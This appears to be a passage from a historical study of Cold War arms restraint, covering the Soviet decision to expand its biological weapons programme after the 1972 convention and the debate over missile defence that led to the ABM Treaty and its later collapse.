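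Bidgood and Revill put less weight on the weapons' defects. In their account, the United States had shown internally that biological weapons could be effective, but it had no compelling strategic reason to keep them alongside its nuclear arsenal. It also feared that the weapons would spread and faced public pressure. Bidgood and Revill compare the decision with Mikhail Gorbachev's halt to nuclear testing in 1985 and the American and Soviet cuts to short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. They suggest that one-sided restraint may be easier when development or production has already levelled off, but caution that three cases cannot establish a general rule. In an annex to their study, Christopher Park proposes that governments disclose more about their biological defence work and classified research. Any state could do this without negotiations, though Park expects more benefit if several did it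 together.

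## A judgement the rival did not share: the Soviet biological weapons programme

Some Soviet officials in the late 1960s thought as little of biological weapons as Nixon's advisers did. The Soviet programme, begun in 1928, was no longer making much progress. Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, later said that it achieved so little that the military command considered closing it. A faction in the Ministry of Defence also argued, as officials in Washington did, that a country with a growing nuclear arsenal did not need biological weapons. Yet between 1969 and 1971 the Soviet leadership decided to rebuild the programme on a far larger scale. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but went ahead with the expansion, and the programme became the largest of its kind any state has run.

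Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two explanations for the slump of the 1960s. Most of the ministry's highest officials had come to believe that nuclear weapons far surpassed chemical and biological ones, and Soviet biology was weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics, had the support of Stalin and then Khrushchev until 1964, and in the early 1970s most Soviet microbiologists still did not understand molecular biology. Better science might win over officials who had only been disappointed by the results, but not those who thought nuclear weapons made biological ones redundant.

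The evidence that Moscow came close to giving up is thin. It is mainly Domaradskij's recollection, and scientists at his level did not have access to high-level decisions. In *Polyakov's Run*, Raymond Garthoff (2000), a former intelligence analyst, describes a top secret decree of 17 August 1967 in which the leadership reviewed what it saw as an extensive and successful American programme of chemical and biological warfare, and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff could find only a reference to the decree in the index of the party's closed files. Zilinskas, who relies on Garthoff's account, treats the decree as support for Domaradskij's story. It seems to be evidence against it, because even if doubters in the ministry wanted to close the programme, their leaders had recently told them to keep up with the Americans.

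### Genetic engineering and its advocates

The American case against biological weapons relied partly on the agents then available being slow, unreliable and hard to control. Genetic engineering, the transfer of genes from one organism to another, raised the possibility of changing these properties. An official could have accepted every technical finding of the 1969 American review and still thought the review out of date a few years later.

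The Soviet leaders, however, revived the programme on a forecast about genetic engineering. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, dates their approval to the end of 1971, and scientists published the first experiments combining DNA from different sources only in 1972. Leitenberg also reports that in 1990, after nearly two decades of work, the Soviet stockpile still contained no genetically modified agents.

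The forecast's main promoter was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who joined the Communist Party at 28 and became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970. In the early 1970s he was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that national defence required using modern biotechnology in weapons, and that this would need the kind of long-term state commitment that had produced the Soviet nuclear bomb. Pasechnik had not read the memorandum himself but knew of it from friends in the Academy.

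Ovchinnikov probably cared more about rescuing Soviet biology than about arming the military. He supposedly remarked that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark exists in more than one version, and Zilinskas allows that it may be apocryphal. But several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a route to political power and research money. In 1985 he told the American geneticist Joshua Lederberg that Brezhnev had backed molecular genetics for its value to medicine and agriculture. He could hardly have told an American about the weapons, so his account is weak evidence of what he had said to Brezhnev.

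Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, since Brezhnev's Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the Ministry of Defence and its General Staff. He found one in Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, an army doctor who had directed the biological programme since the 1950s and had to defend it against the doubters. Genetic engineering let Smirnov argue that the programme's poor results no longer showed what a new one could achieve, and that the Americans might get there first. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov's evidence of American intentions included a 1970 article in a US Army journal that speculated about future biological weapons. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Soviet officers probably assumed the same was true in America.

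Neither man had to show that the weapons would be useful in a war. Their superiors could not easily test the claim, because it concerned a technology that barely existed and a supposedly secret American effort. The scientists who understood the technology best also stood to receive the money. The episode fits Cross and Carus's finding that influential scientists started several national programmes before the armed forces had worked out a use for the weapons.

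### Six factors and the gaps in the evidence

Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- The existing programme gave the advocates an institution to build on, even if some officers thought it ineffective.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could provide cover.
- Leading scientists persuaded the Politburo that the country had to import the new techniques and match American work on weapons.
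- The armed forces were inclined to acquire any new Western military technology and had ample money to do so.
- The General Staff thought that advanced biological weapons could help it in a war with the United States or China.
- The leadership expected to keep the programme secret.

The cover was Biopreparat, an organisation that the leadership created under a secret edict of 1971. It was ostensibly civilian but answered to a new General Staff directorate led by Smirnov. A further edict in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, so civilian science also received the support that Ovchinnikov had wanted. The weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities under Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health.

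Only the point about war with the United States or China concerns what the weapons would do for their owner. The others explain why the programme had support and money and could be hidden. This may be why the redundancy argument, which most of Nixon's advisers accepted, did not prevail in Moscow. After the Cold War, General Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, said that chemical weapons had lost their importance once nuclear weapons existed, but that the Soviet Union had matched every American type because it "could not concede" superiority in the field. He treated matching as a requirement in itself, whereas the American staff in 1969 had considered whether matching a Soviet biological arsenal would bring any benefit. Danilevich was not asked about biological weapons, but if officers took the same view of them, the belief that they were redundant would not have been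 enough to stop the programme.

A government cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having, so after 1972 the weapons could be useful only if Soviet forces used them or were preparing to. Zilinskas suggests that planners wanted to surprise the United States in a nuclear war and gain an advantage in the recovery afterwards. But Leitenberg found that the delivery systems the Soviet Union built could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and he concludes that the targets would have been in Europe and China. Either the planners had a different purpose, or the programme never achieved the one Zilinskas proposes.

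Zilinskas's account is a reconstruction, and he often writes "probably" or "likely". The Soviet papers on the decision remain secret, and the officers who ran the programme have said nothing about it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. Most of his information comes from defectors and former Biopreparat scientists, who learned about military thinking from conversations with military colleagues. American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners about strategy between 1990 and 1993, but the word "biological" does not appear in the two volumes of results. Zilinskas and Leitenberg had published a 900-page history of the programme in 2012, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they could not determine why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack.

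The strongest evidence concerns who promoted the programme and how they organised it. Accounts of what Brezhnev or the General Staff believed about the weapons rest largely on inference. Zilinskas writes that there was probably no opposition within the General Staff to acquiring new weapons through biotechnology, but he also describes officers who thought biological weapons unnecessary. Both can be true if those officers objected only to the old programme, but nobody has found a document that shows what changed their minds.

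### Disbelief in the American renunciation

Soviet weapons scientists had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the security service, told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought the briefings crude. The health minister, Boris Petrovsky, saw an American facility during its conversion to cancer research in August 1972 and complained that his visit had been superficial. The usual Soviet theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. This was false but not absurd, because before 1969 the American programme had placed 288 contracts with educational institutions and 440 with industrial firms. The closure of an army laboratory therefore did not prove that the work had ended.

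It is hard to tell how many senior officials believed the theory. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, came to think they had known all along that it was false. A review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books quotes his argument that Soviet intelligence was too good to have missed an American programme, and that leaders kept up the fiction to give their scientists a sense of urgency. In December 1991 he joined a delegation to inspect American sites. His superior told him to come back with evidence of weapons whatever he saw, but he found none. Alibek believed he had been deceived himself, but he was inferring what his superiors knew. CBS News reported that American officials considered him credible on the programme's structure but less reliable on political and military questions.

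Soviet propaganda makes the question harder to answer. According to *Russian Disinformation Campaigns re Biological Weapons in the Putin Era*, the Soviet Union almost continuously made false claims from 1949 to 1988 that the United States had used biological weapons. Officials who spread such claims knew that at least some were invented. Lower-ranking officials may have believed them, and the military intelligence service habitually exaggerated American capabilities to the General Staff.

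Even if Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had stopped, they could have regarded the renunciation as a trick. Matthew Meselson, the biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up the weapons, raised this possibility in an interview for PBS's *Plague War*. The United States had developed, produced and successfully tested its weapons before stopping, so a mutual ban could look like an attempt to freeze the Soviet Union in an inferior position. Meselson did not know whether anyone in Moscow had thought this. But the suspicion would have had some basis, because the United States still knew how to make the weapons, and Kissinger had reassured doubters in his 1969 notes that it could quickly resume production.

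Meselson offered two other guesses. Soviet leaders may have accepted that the renunciation was genuine and kept the weapons as a hedge against weaknesses elsewhere in their forces, or the programme may have continued without serious review by the leadership. In its official 1992 declaration, Russia said that the Soviet Union had known it was behind in 1969 and had built standby plants to produce weapons on demand. That explanation was convenient, because the convention does not explicitly ban building such plants. The explanation also leaves out the stockpiles that Leitenberg describes.

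Whether Soviet leaders believed Nixon's renunciation would have mattered only if they preferred a world without biological weapons to a Soviet monopoly, as in an assurance game. Proof that the Americans had stopped could then have changed their decision. In a prisoner's dilemma, a government builds the weapon whether or not it believes its rival has stopped, either to get ahead or to avoid falling behind.

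Some evidence suggests that Soviet leaders wanted to get ahead. They saw the convention as an opportunity to acquire a monopoly, according to the reviewer of Alibek's memoir. Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the country would cooperate with the West for a time but continue massive military programmes, to gain the upper hand by the mid-1980s. But he was answering critics of his policy of improved relations, so he had reason to sound tough. The Soviet programme also continued for two decades while Soviet intelligence failed to find an American one. This suggests that the programme was not sustained by disbelief that the United States had given up its own, though such disbelief may have helped to start it.

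### The American deception operation

American agencies gave Moscow false evidence for the suspicion that Nixon was trying to dispel. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. Leitenberg says that after November 1969 they also used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was continuing a covert offensive biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of the messages until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

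Garthoff reportedly told a conference at Princeton that an American double-agent operation might have spurred the Soviet Union to make more lethal chemical and biological agents. This is weak evidence, because Ramsay's *Cold War Stories* took the report from a newsletter, and the operation was mainly about chemical weapons.

In their joint history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. They also wrote that it may have led to the "massive expansion" of one part of the programme, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). But two years later, having interviewed former Politburo staff, Foreign Ministry officials and senior scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. He added that there is no mention of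 the deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992.

Those papers date from at least 14 years after the decision, so what they omit is weak evidence of what persuaded anyone in 1971. The false messages could have had some influence, because they overlapped with Ovchinnikov's campaign and ended a few months before the approval, which Leitenberg dates to the end of that year. But in 1967, when the American programme was real, the Soviet Union had ordered its forces to match it, and Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had their own reasons for wanting expansion. Zilinskas does not include the deception among his six factors. At most, it probably made it easier to win an argument that already had powerful supporters.

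The operation still damaged the American attempt to build trust. Nixon's public statement was easy to make, and a suspicious government could dismiss it as propaganda. The double agent's reports would have looked more credible because they seemed to reveal what Washington wanted to hide. Opening laboratories to visitors could not easily disprove them, since the agent had said the work was going on somewhere else.

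### Whether the cheating harmed the United States

Meselson argued in the PBS interview that Nixon's decision was right even though the Soviet Union cheated, because the United States still did not need biological weapons. An American arsenal would also have made it impossible to press other countries to stop. Meselson called it a myth that American experts had thought the weapons could not kill people.

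The history of the Soviet programme supports part of this argument. The programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one, and it continued while the United States had its own arsenal. American weapons did not deter it, and the 1967 decree suggests that they encouraged it. Leitenberg adds that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already visible in the American programme, and that Soviet engineers apparently copied American designs from reports the Pentagon had carelessly published. If the Americans had continued their programme, they would probably have given the Soviet Union more to copy.

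This supports the judgement that matching the Soviet programme would not have helped, but the programme still exposed the United States and its allies to a risk their governments did not know about. American forces and allies in Europe were within range, and in Zilinskas's view every NATO country was poorly prepared for an attack. Christopher Davis, a former British intelligence specialist, told PBS that the treaty had made the West complacent and that the belief that the weapons did not work had made this worse. His complaint is a good argument for better intelligence and defences, both of which the United States could have had without a biological arsenal. The Soviet Union never used the weapons against the West. The known deaths were Soviet, from a 1979 accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk that killed at least 68 people.

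The American position was weaker in assuming that inspection could wait. Secrecy had made the programme attractive, and later made it hard to give up. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers from the last years of Soviet rule. In January 1990 the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected to a Foreign Ministry proposal to exchange information with the Americans because the exchange would contradict earlier Soviet denials. Officials also misled one another, and a report to Mikhail Gorbachev that May gave a very selective history of the programme.

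American and British leaders and officials raised the Soviet programme with Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. American and British experts visited some sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than they had arrived, although their hosts tried to mislead them. This suggests that even limited inspections in the 1970s might have revealed something. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, and Russia agreed that September to open its military laboratories. The talks on access broke down in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

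## A gain the other side can cancel: missile defence and the ABM Treaty

While the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme, its diplomats were negotiating with the United States over missile defence. The American argument for restraint differed from the one made about biological weapons. Few people doubted that a country would benefit from being able to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, but critics expected that the other side could restore the threat by adding missiles, warheads and decoys.

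Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made this case in the Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), a draft memorandum to Johnson. He was under pressure to build a missile defence system. The Soviet Union had begun installing interceptors around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted an American system called Nike-X, and Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for its production.

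### The offset argument in figures

McNamara believed that American security rested on the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy the Soviet Union, an ability planners called assured destruction. He thought that killing a fifth to a third of the Soviet population and wrecking at least half of the country's industry would be enough. He assumed that Soviet leaders wanted the same ability against the United States. If so, an American defence good enough to threaten that ability would lead them to build more weapons, and they had the money and technology to do it. Both countries would then have spent a great deal, and Americans would be in about as much danger as before.

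Nike-X would combine long-range interceptors, which attacked warheads above the atmosphere, with fast short-range ones to catch those that got through. A lighter version would give 25 cities this second layer and cost $8.2 billion to build, while a heavier version would cover 50 cities and cost $17.6 billion. McNamara expected the final costs to be 50 to 100 per cent higher. He thought that the cities left out would then demand protection too, and that the country would end up spending about $40 billion over ten years.

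The Pentagon estimated how many Americans would die in an all-out war in 1976, with and without a Soviet response to the missile defence. It assumed the Soviets would respond with 200 mobile missiles to the lighter version of the defence, or 650 to the heavier one.

| American deaths (millions) | Soviet Union strikes first, no response | Soviet Union strikes first, with response | United States strikes first, no response | United States strikes first, with response |
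|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Lighter Nike-X | 15 | 90 | 15 | 75 |
| Heavier Nike-X | 10 | 75 | 5 | 70 |

If the Soviet Union struck first, the lighter defence would save 85 million lives without a Soviet response and 10 million with one. The heavier defence would save 25 million even after the response. McNamara wrote that the damage "would not be reduced in any meaningful sense", but what counts as meaningful was his judgement. The estimates assumed that the interceptors worked well, and his staff warned that small changes in the forces or the pattern of attack would alter the results greatly.

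The cost comparison did not always favour the attacker. The cost of answering Nike-X with mobile missiles depended on how many Americans Soviet leaders thought they needed to be able to kill after an American first strike. To cancel each dollar of American spending, the Soviet Union would have to spend 25 cents if 22 million was enough, 50 cents for 33 million, a dollar for 44 million and $1.67 for 66 million. McNamara's standard for deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill at least a fifth of its population. A fifth of the American population would have been about 44 million people, so the mobile missiles would have cost the Soviet Union at least as much as the defence cost the United States.

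McNamara also considered a cheaper Soviet response. By putting several warheads and decoys on its existing heavy missiles, the Soviet Union could raise American deaths in a Soviet first strike back to about 90 million against the lighter defence and 60 million against the heavier one, at "a fraction of the cost" of Nike-X. But he had no direct evidence that Soviet engineers were developing such warheads, so the low cost was a forecast. The argument depended more on Soviet determination than on low cost, because a government that regards retaliation as essential may well pay $1.67 to cancel a dollar's worth of defence if it can afford to.

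The best evidence that a government would react this way came from the United States. In five or six years it had spent about $1.2 billion on decoys and other means of getting its missiles past Soviet defences. It was also developing missiles with several warheads, partly as a hedge against a large Soviet ABM system. Air defence was a discouraging precedent, since the Soviet Union had spent heavily on it for more than a decade and the Pentagon still expected about 85 per cent of American bombers to get through.

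Johnson heard both sides on 4 January 1967, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). General Earle Wheeler, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, argued that defending 25 cities would protect many people, though he did not promise to stop every missile. He also argued that uncertainty about the result of an attack would make Soviet leaders more cautious in a crisis. All the scientists present opposed a heavy system. Herbert York, a former head of Pentagon research, said that the defence would put fewer lives at risk if it were the last move in the arms race, but that it would not be the last.

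York's answer addresses the death toll but not Wheeler's point about caution. A Soviet leader might remain unsure about an untried defence even after adding missiles. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's former science adviser, thought this uncertainty would do harm, because each side would overbuild to compensate for the other's defence and more people would die in a war.

The offset argument was much weaker against a poor opponent. McNamara estimated that 25 Chinese missiles could kill 4 per cent of Americans, and that a $3.3 billion defence could prevent almost all of those deaths. He thought modest improvements would keep the damage low well beyond 1985. He recommended waiting only because the United States could build the defence faster than China could build the missiles.

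An official who accepted McNamara's reasoning had no need to copy a Soviet defence. McNamara told Johnson that it made no difference what kind of system the Soviet Union was building, because none could be effective, and he attributed the interceptors around Moscow to an "almost theological desire" to protect the city. A treaty would still save the United States the cost of penetrating Soviet defences, and officials would not have to explain to voters why Russians had a defence and they did not. *The Purposes of Arms Control* adds that Johnson feared conservatives would punish him if the United States alone held back.

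### Kosygin, Glassboro and the scientists

American officials had been trying out the idea on Soviet diplomats since at least January 1964, when William Foster, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch that both countries could give up large ABM systems. Nazarkin, who later led a Soviet arms control delegation, repeats the story from Dobrynin's memoirs in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*. He sums up his government's view at the time as "Defense is moral and offense is immoral".

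The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, defended that view in London in February 1967. A British diplomat let an American official copy parts of the record, which appear in the State Department's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967). The British foreign secretary had asked the Soviet Union to consider a mutual halt to ABM systems. Kosygin attacked what he took to be the American reasoning, that countries should forgo defences because offensive weapons were cheaper. He asked what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way". Yet he said he fully understood that defences spurred the other side to develop new offensive weapons. He found defences very costly and did not want to build them, but he expected any money saved on them to go into offensive weapons, so he saw no point in limiting defences alone.

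Kosygin therefore accepted, months before McNamara had a chance to persuade him in person, that defences were expensive and provoked a response. He disagreed with McNamara about what policy should follow. His early acceptance of these points complicates any account in which Americans taught Soviet leaders the offset argument.

Johnson and McNamara met Kosygin at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro*, written by Read for the State Department, summarises their exchanges. At lunch on 23 June, McNamara proposed limits on both offensive and defensive weapons. Kosygin replied as if McNamara had proposed limiting only defences, and said he would agree if McNamara considered the whole arms race. That afternoon he was "still shocked" by a speech in which McNamara had described offensive weapons as cheaper than defensive ones, which he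 thought showed a commercial approach to the problem. Two days later he said he saw little real chance of disarmament while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

In August Dobrynin told the American ambassador in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, that the meeting had been badly arranged. He thought the large audience had inhibited McNamara, who had been much more convincing when the two spoke in private. The lunch had also broken up before McNamara finished. Dobrynin added that a diplomat could hardly defend an agreement of this kind, because its opponents raised technical points he could not dispute. Thompson assumed these opponents were the Soviet military and concluded that the government had debated the matter at length.

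Soviet scientists were better able to argue technical points, and some of them had known their American counterparts for years through Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. The two sides met in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The Americans included Wiesner, the missile defence specialist Jack Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then an academic. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records the meeting.

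The Soviet chairman, Mikhail Millionshchikov, put ways of reducing ABM systems and "keeping them thin" on the agenda. This was a change from 1964, when he had heard Ruina call for a ban on defences. He recalled that the Soviet side had opposed the idea then and had not even thought it worth analysing. After the destruction of the Second World War, he said, they could not have put such a ban to their own public. He welcomed the Americans' new willingness to discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which was a move towards what Kosygin had been demanding.

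The Soviet scientists were divided or unconvinced about the argument that an opponent would offset missile defences. The American George Rathjens told them that the United States was putting several warheads on its missiles in response to Soviet defences. Academician A. N. Shchukin disagreed that Soviet defences were the cause, and still thought it perfectly moral to improve defences. His colleague Blagonravov granted that defences could affect the number of an opponent's missiles, but expected the missiles' accuracy and reliability to improve anyway.

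Shchukin also saw a flaw in the idea of a thin defence. He understood the Americans to mean a system that did not affect the balance between offence and defence, and he said such a system would be a cobweb that stopped nothing. The Americans replied that a thin system could still work against a third country. By then Washington had decided to build one, which Ruina described as mainly a protection against China. But Shchukin thought any system against third countries was bound to be ambiguous, and the Americans had the same worry about Soviet defences.

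Millionshchikov did not feel ready to take any of this to his government. He said that his leaders would examine him like a student and that he would not be able to answer their questions.

### When and why the Soviet position changed

In July 1968 the two governments announced that they would negotiate on strategic weapons. The talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969, and the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he was concerned that ABM systems were destabilising. The official Soviet view had therefore changed between the end of 1967 and the end of 1969. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified American documents to trace what followed. In April 1970 the United States offered to let each country defend only its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected a refusal, and thinks the Soviet delegation's interest must have startled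 them. Moscow strongly reaffirmed its position in August.

One explanation is that the American argument eventually persuaded Soviet leaders. Nazarkin writes that "in the long run, American reasons reached Soviet leaders" and led them to accept negotiations on both kinds of weapon. At a 1994 conference of former officials, transcribed by Savranskaya and Welch in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Dobrynin said that the Foreign Ministry did not discuss nuclear doctrine with the General Staff, and that Soviet diplomats knew about nuclear war only from American sources. Those diplomats could easily have absorbed American concepts. But the officers responsible for the Moscow system had their own information, and their agreement mattered more.

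Those officers had their own reasons to lower their expectations. In August 1970 CIA analysts reported that the Soviet Union had greatly reduced its plans for defending Moscow. They thought Soviet planners had probably recognised that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors. Soviet papers support this low estimate. According to a 1985 memorandum, published in part in *Very modest expectations* (Podvig, 2012), the system then protecting Moscow could stop a single long-range missile from some directions, and its planned successor would stop one or two. By "missile" Soviet officials probably meant a warhead surrounded by decoys.

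The memorandum was written 13 years after the treaty, so it does not show what Kosygin or Brezhnev had heard in 1969. Other papers in the same archive suggest that Soviet officials had not given up on missile defence. A plan approved in 1978 called for a larger system around Moscow and its industrial region, and later for one that would also cover other important centres. In 1985 Soviet engineers were developing two more systems, and the memorandum acknowledged that deploying them would be inconsistent with the treaty. Officials may have thought the existing technology was poor while hoping for something better.

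The Soviet Union also had to worry about a competing American system. In February 1967 Kosygin thought the United States was doing less work on missile defence than his own country. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev, whom Nazarkin quotes, says his government at first preferred to limit offensive weapons because it was making progress on defence, while the Americans had a huge advantage in offence. That reasoning weakened in August 1969, when the Senate approved the first stage of Safeguard, Nixon's plan for a dozen ABM sites. Semenov raised his objections to ABM systems in the talks that opened three months later.

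The timing suggests that fear of American technology played a part, but it could also fit a growing belief that the technology could be offset. These explanations partly conflict, because an official who was sure that a few decoys would defeat Safeguard had little reason to fear it, apart from the cost and delay of making the decoys.

### The terms of the treaty

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country could defend two places, its capital and one field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The treaty prohibited either country from defending its whole territory. It also banned developing, testing or deploying ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It limited radars and barred both sides from turning anti-aircraft missiles into a disguised ABM system. A party could withdraw on six months' notice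 if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The preamble, in Russian Life's *1972 ABM Treaty* (2012), links these limits to the offset argument. In it, the two governments stated that limiting ABM systems "would be a substantial factor in curbing the race" in offensive arms. Nixon and Brezhnev signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles during the same visit.

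In 1974 the two countries reduced the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow, and the United States kept a site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. For the rest of the Cold War, only the Soviet Union had a defence against long-range missiles. American governments tolerated this, which is some of the best evidence that they thought they lost little when only their rival had such a defence. They were no doubt also glad to save the money.

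### Shared ideas or separate motives

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the treaty to a group of American specialists. He calls them an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and pursue a common policy. In his account, the American government chose their theory of arms control as its basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the treaty embodied them.

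The negotiations offer some support for this. The Soviets proposed the ban on nationwide defence that the theory recommended, so Washington did not have to impose it. Burr reports that the Americans readily accepted the proposal. Kissinger told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences reduced the incentive to keep deploying offensive weapons.

Pugwash's role is harder to establish. Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* argues that scientists and peace activists working across borders had an important effect on the Soviet side. Lecture slides from ICTP, an international physics centre in Trieste, reproduce a 1972 draft report in which Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty among the results of Pugwash proposals. But he was reporting on the movement's achievements to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and he also credited it with five other treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention.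 A case study, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, suggests that the scientists' talks may have been necessary for Soviet negotiators to propose extensive limits, but probably were not necessary for the treaty.

Adler's account fits Washington less well, because several officials who shaped Nixon's policy did not hold the theory. In May 1969 Kissinger advised the president that an ABM ban was probably not in the American interest, since it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. He thought a president's resolve in a crisis might depend on how much damage the Soviet Union could do. McNamara, by contrast, thought both sides would suffer so badly in any case that such differences hardly mattered.

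Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce a far better defence than anything the Soviet Union could build. *The Purposes of Arms Control* attributes their support for a treaty to the mood in Congress. The Senate had split 50–50 on the first stage of Safeguard, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not soon get the dozen sites they wanted, and they preferred strict limits to a race in which only the Soviet Union could build. When it later seemed that Congress might pay for four sites, they pressed for a treaty that allowed the United States four and the Soviet Union one.

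Officials who sought an advantage failed to get that ratio, but they did secure a right to withdraw and freedom to continue research. They expected the United States to return to missile defence once the technology and the politics had improved. American officials made a similar argument in *Special SALT BriefNotes* (May 1972): "Nothing is lost; in fact, we gain time to develop hard-site defense", meaning the defence of missile silos.

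Nixon and Kissinger also wanted a limit on Soviet missiles in return for limiting Safeguard. The Soviet missile force was growing, while the United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles and was relying on adding warheads to those it had. Although Congress was reluctant to fund Safeguard, the system could still be worth trading for that limit.

These motives explain the positions of Nixon's officials better than Adler's theory does, but they depend on Congress's refusal to pay, which also needs explaining. According to Burr, opponents of the system were concerned about the arms race, technical problems and the influence of the defence industry. The first two were the scientists' main themes, and Wiesner had attacked the ABM decision in the popular magazine *Look*. If such arguments moved even a few senators in a tied vote, the experts influenced the treaty without having to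 change Laird's or Packard's mind, because they left both men without the money for an alternative.

### From Star Wars to withdrawal

President Ronald Reagan revived the question in 1983 with the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence research programme that included weapons in space. Critics called it Star Wars. In 1985 his administration adopted a new reading of the treaty that would have allowed it to develop and test systems based on new physical principles. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, gives the US Senate more credit than the Soviet Union for defeating this reading.

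The two governments had almost swapped the positions they held at Glassboro. Soviet officials now insisted on strict limits, and a committee of Soviet scientists argued to their own leaders that a missile defence could be offset. According to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*, the physicist Roald Sagdeev led studies that advised against copying SDI and recommended much cheaper countermeasures.

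Soviet leaders still fought hard to stop SDI. Nazarkin reports that they feared space weapons could also attack satellites and that a shield would encourage the United States to strike first. The second fear shows a limit of the offset argument. A defence that could not stop a full attack might cope with the few missiles left after a first strike, so the retaliating side's countermeasures have to work even when its force is badly damaged.

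At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that both sides promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. Nazarkin suspects the idea came from military planners who thought ten years would be enough to develop reliable ways to get through the shield. Podvig thinks it may have been a propaganda move that the military had not approved.

Podvig studied Soviet documents for the journal *Science & Global Security* and found that SDI did not hasten the Cold War's end. Some of SDI's supporters believe that it forced Soviet leaders to accept defeat by threatening them with a race they could not afford. The new technologies were not ready to deploy when Reagan left office, so SDI never tested the offset argument in practice.

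Russian policy then softened for a time. In January 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said that Russia was ready to build and operate a global missile defence jointly with the United States. Podvig attributes this enthusiasm to hopes of partnership and to Russian companies' hopes of American contracts. Both hopes had faded by 1995, when Yeltsin told the Russian parliament that further cuts in nuclear weapons depended on keeping the ABM Treaty as signed. Russia's view of missile defence changed with its relations with the United States, not because of any new discovery about the cost of interceptors.

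Meanwhile, American officials grew more concerned that countries such as North Korea and Iraq might one day have a few long-range missiles. Supporters of missile defence also thought the technology had become good enough for serious testing. Bill Clinton's administration tried to amend the treaty, but Russia refused. George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

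Moscow had warned in 1991 that it might leave START, a treaty on offensive weapons, if the United States broke or disrupted the ABM Treaty. It did not carry out the threat.

### Golden Dome and the limits of the argument

McNamara had argued that a rich rival with a large arsenal would cancel out a defence, and Bush's case for withdrawal did not refute this. McNamara's figures for China suggested that a modest defence could work against a small force, and a system aimed at North Korea relies on the same distinction between large and small arsenals. The offset argument had lost much of its influence because American policymakers were thinking about a different opponent.

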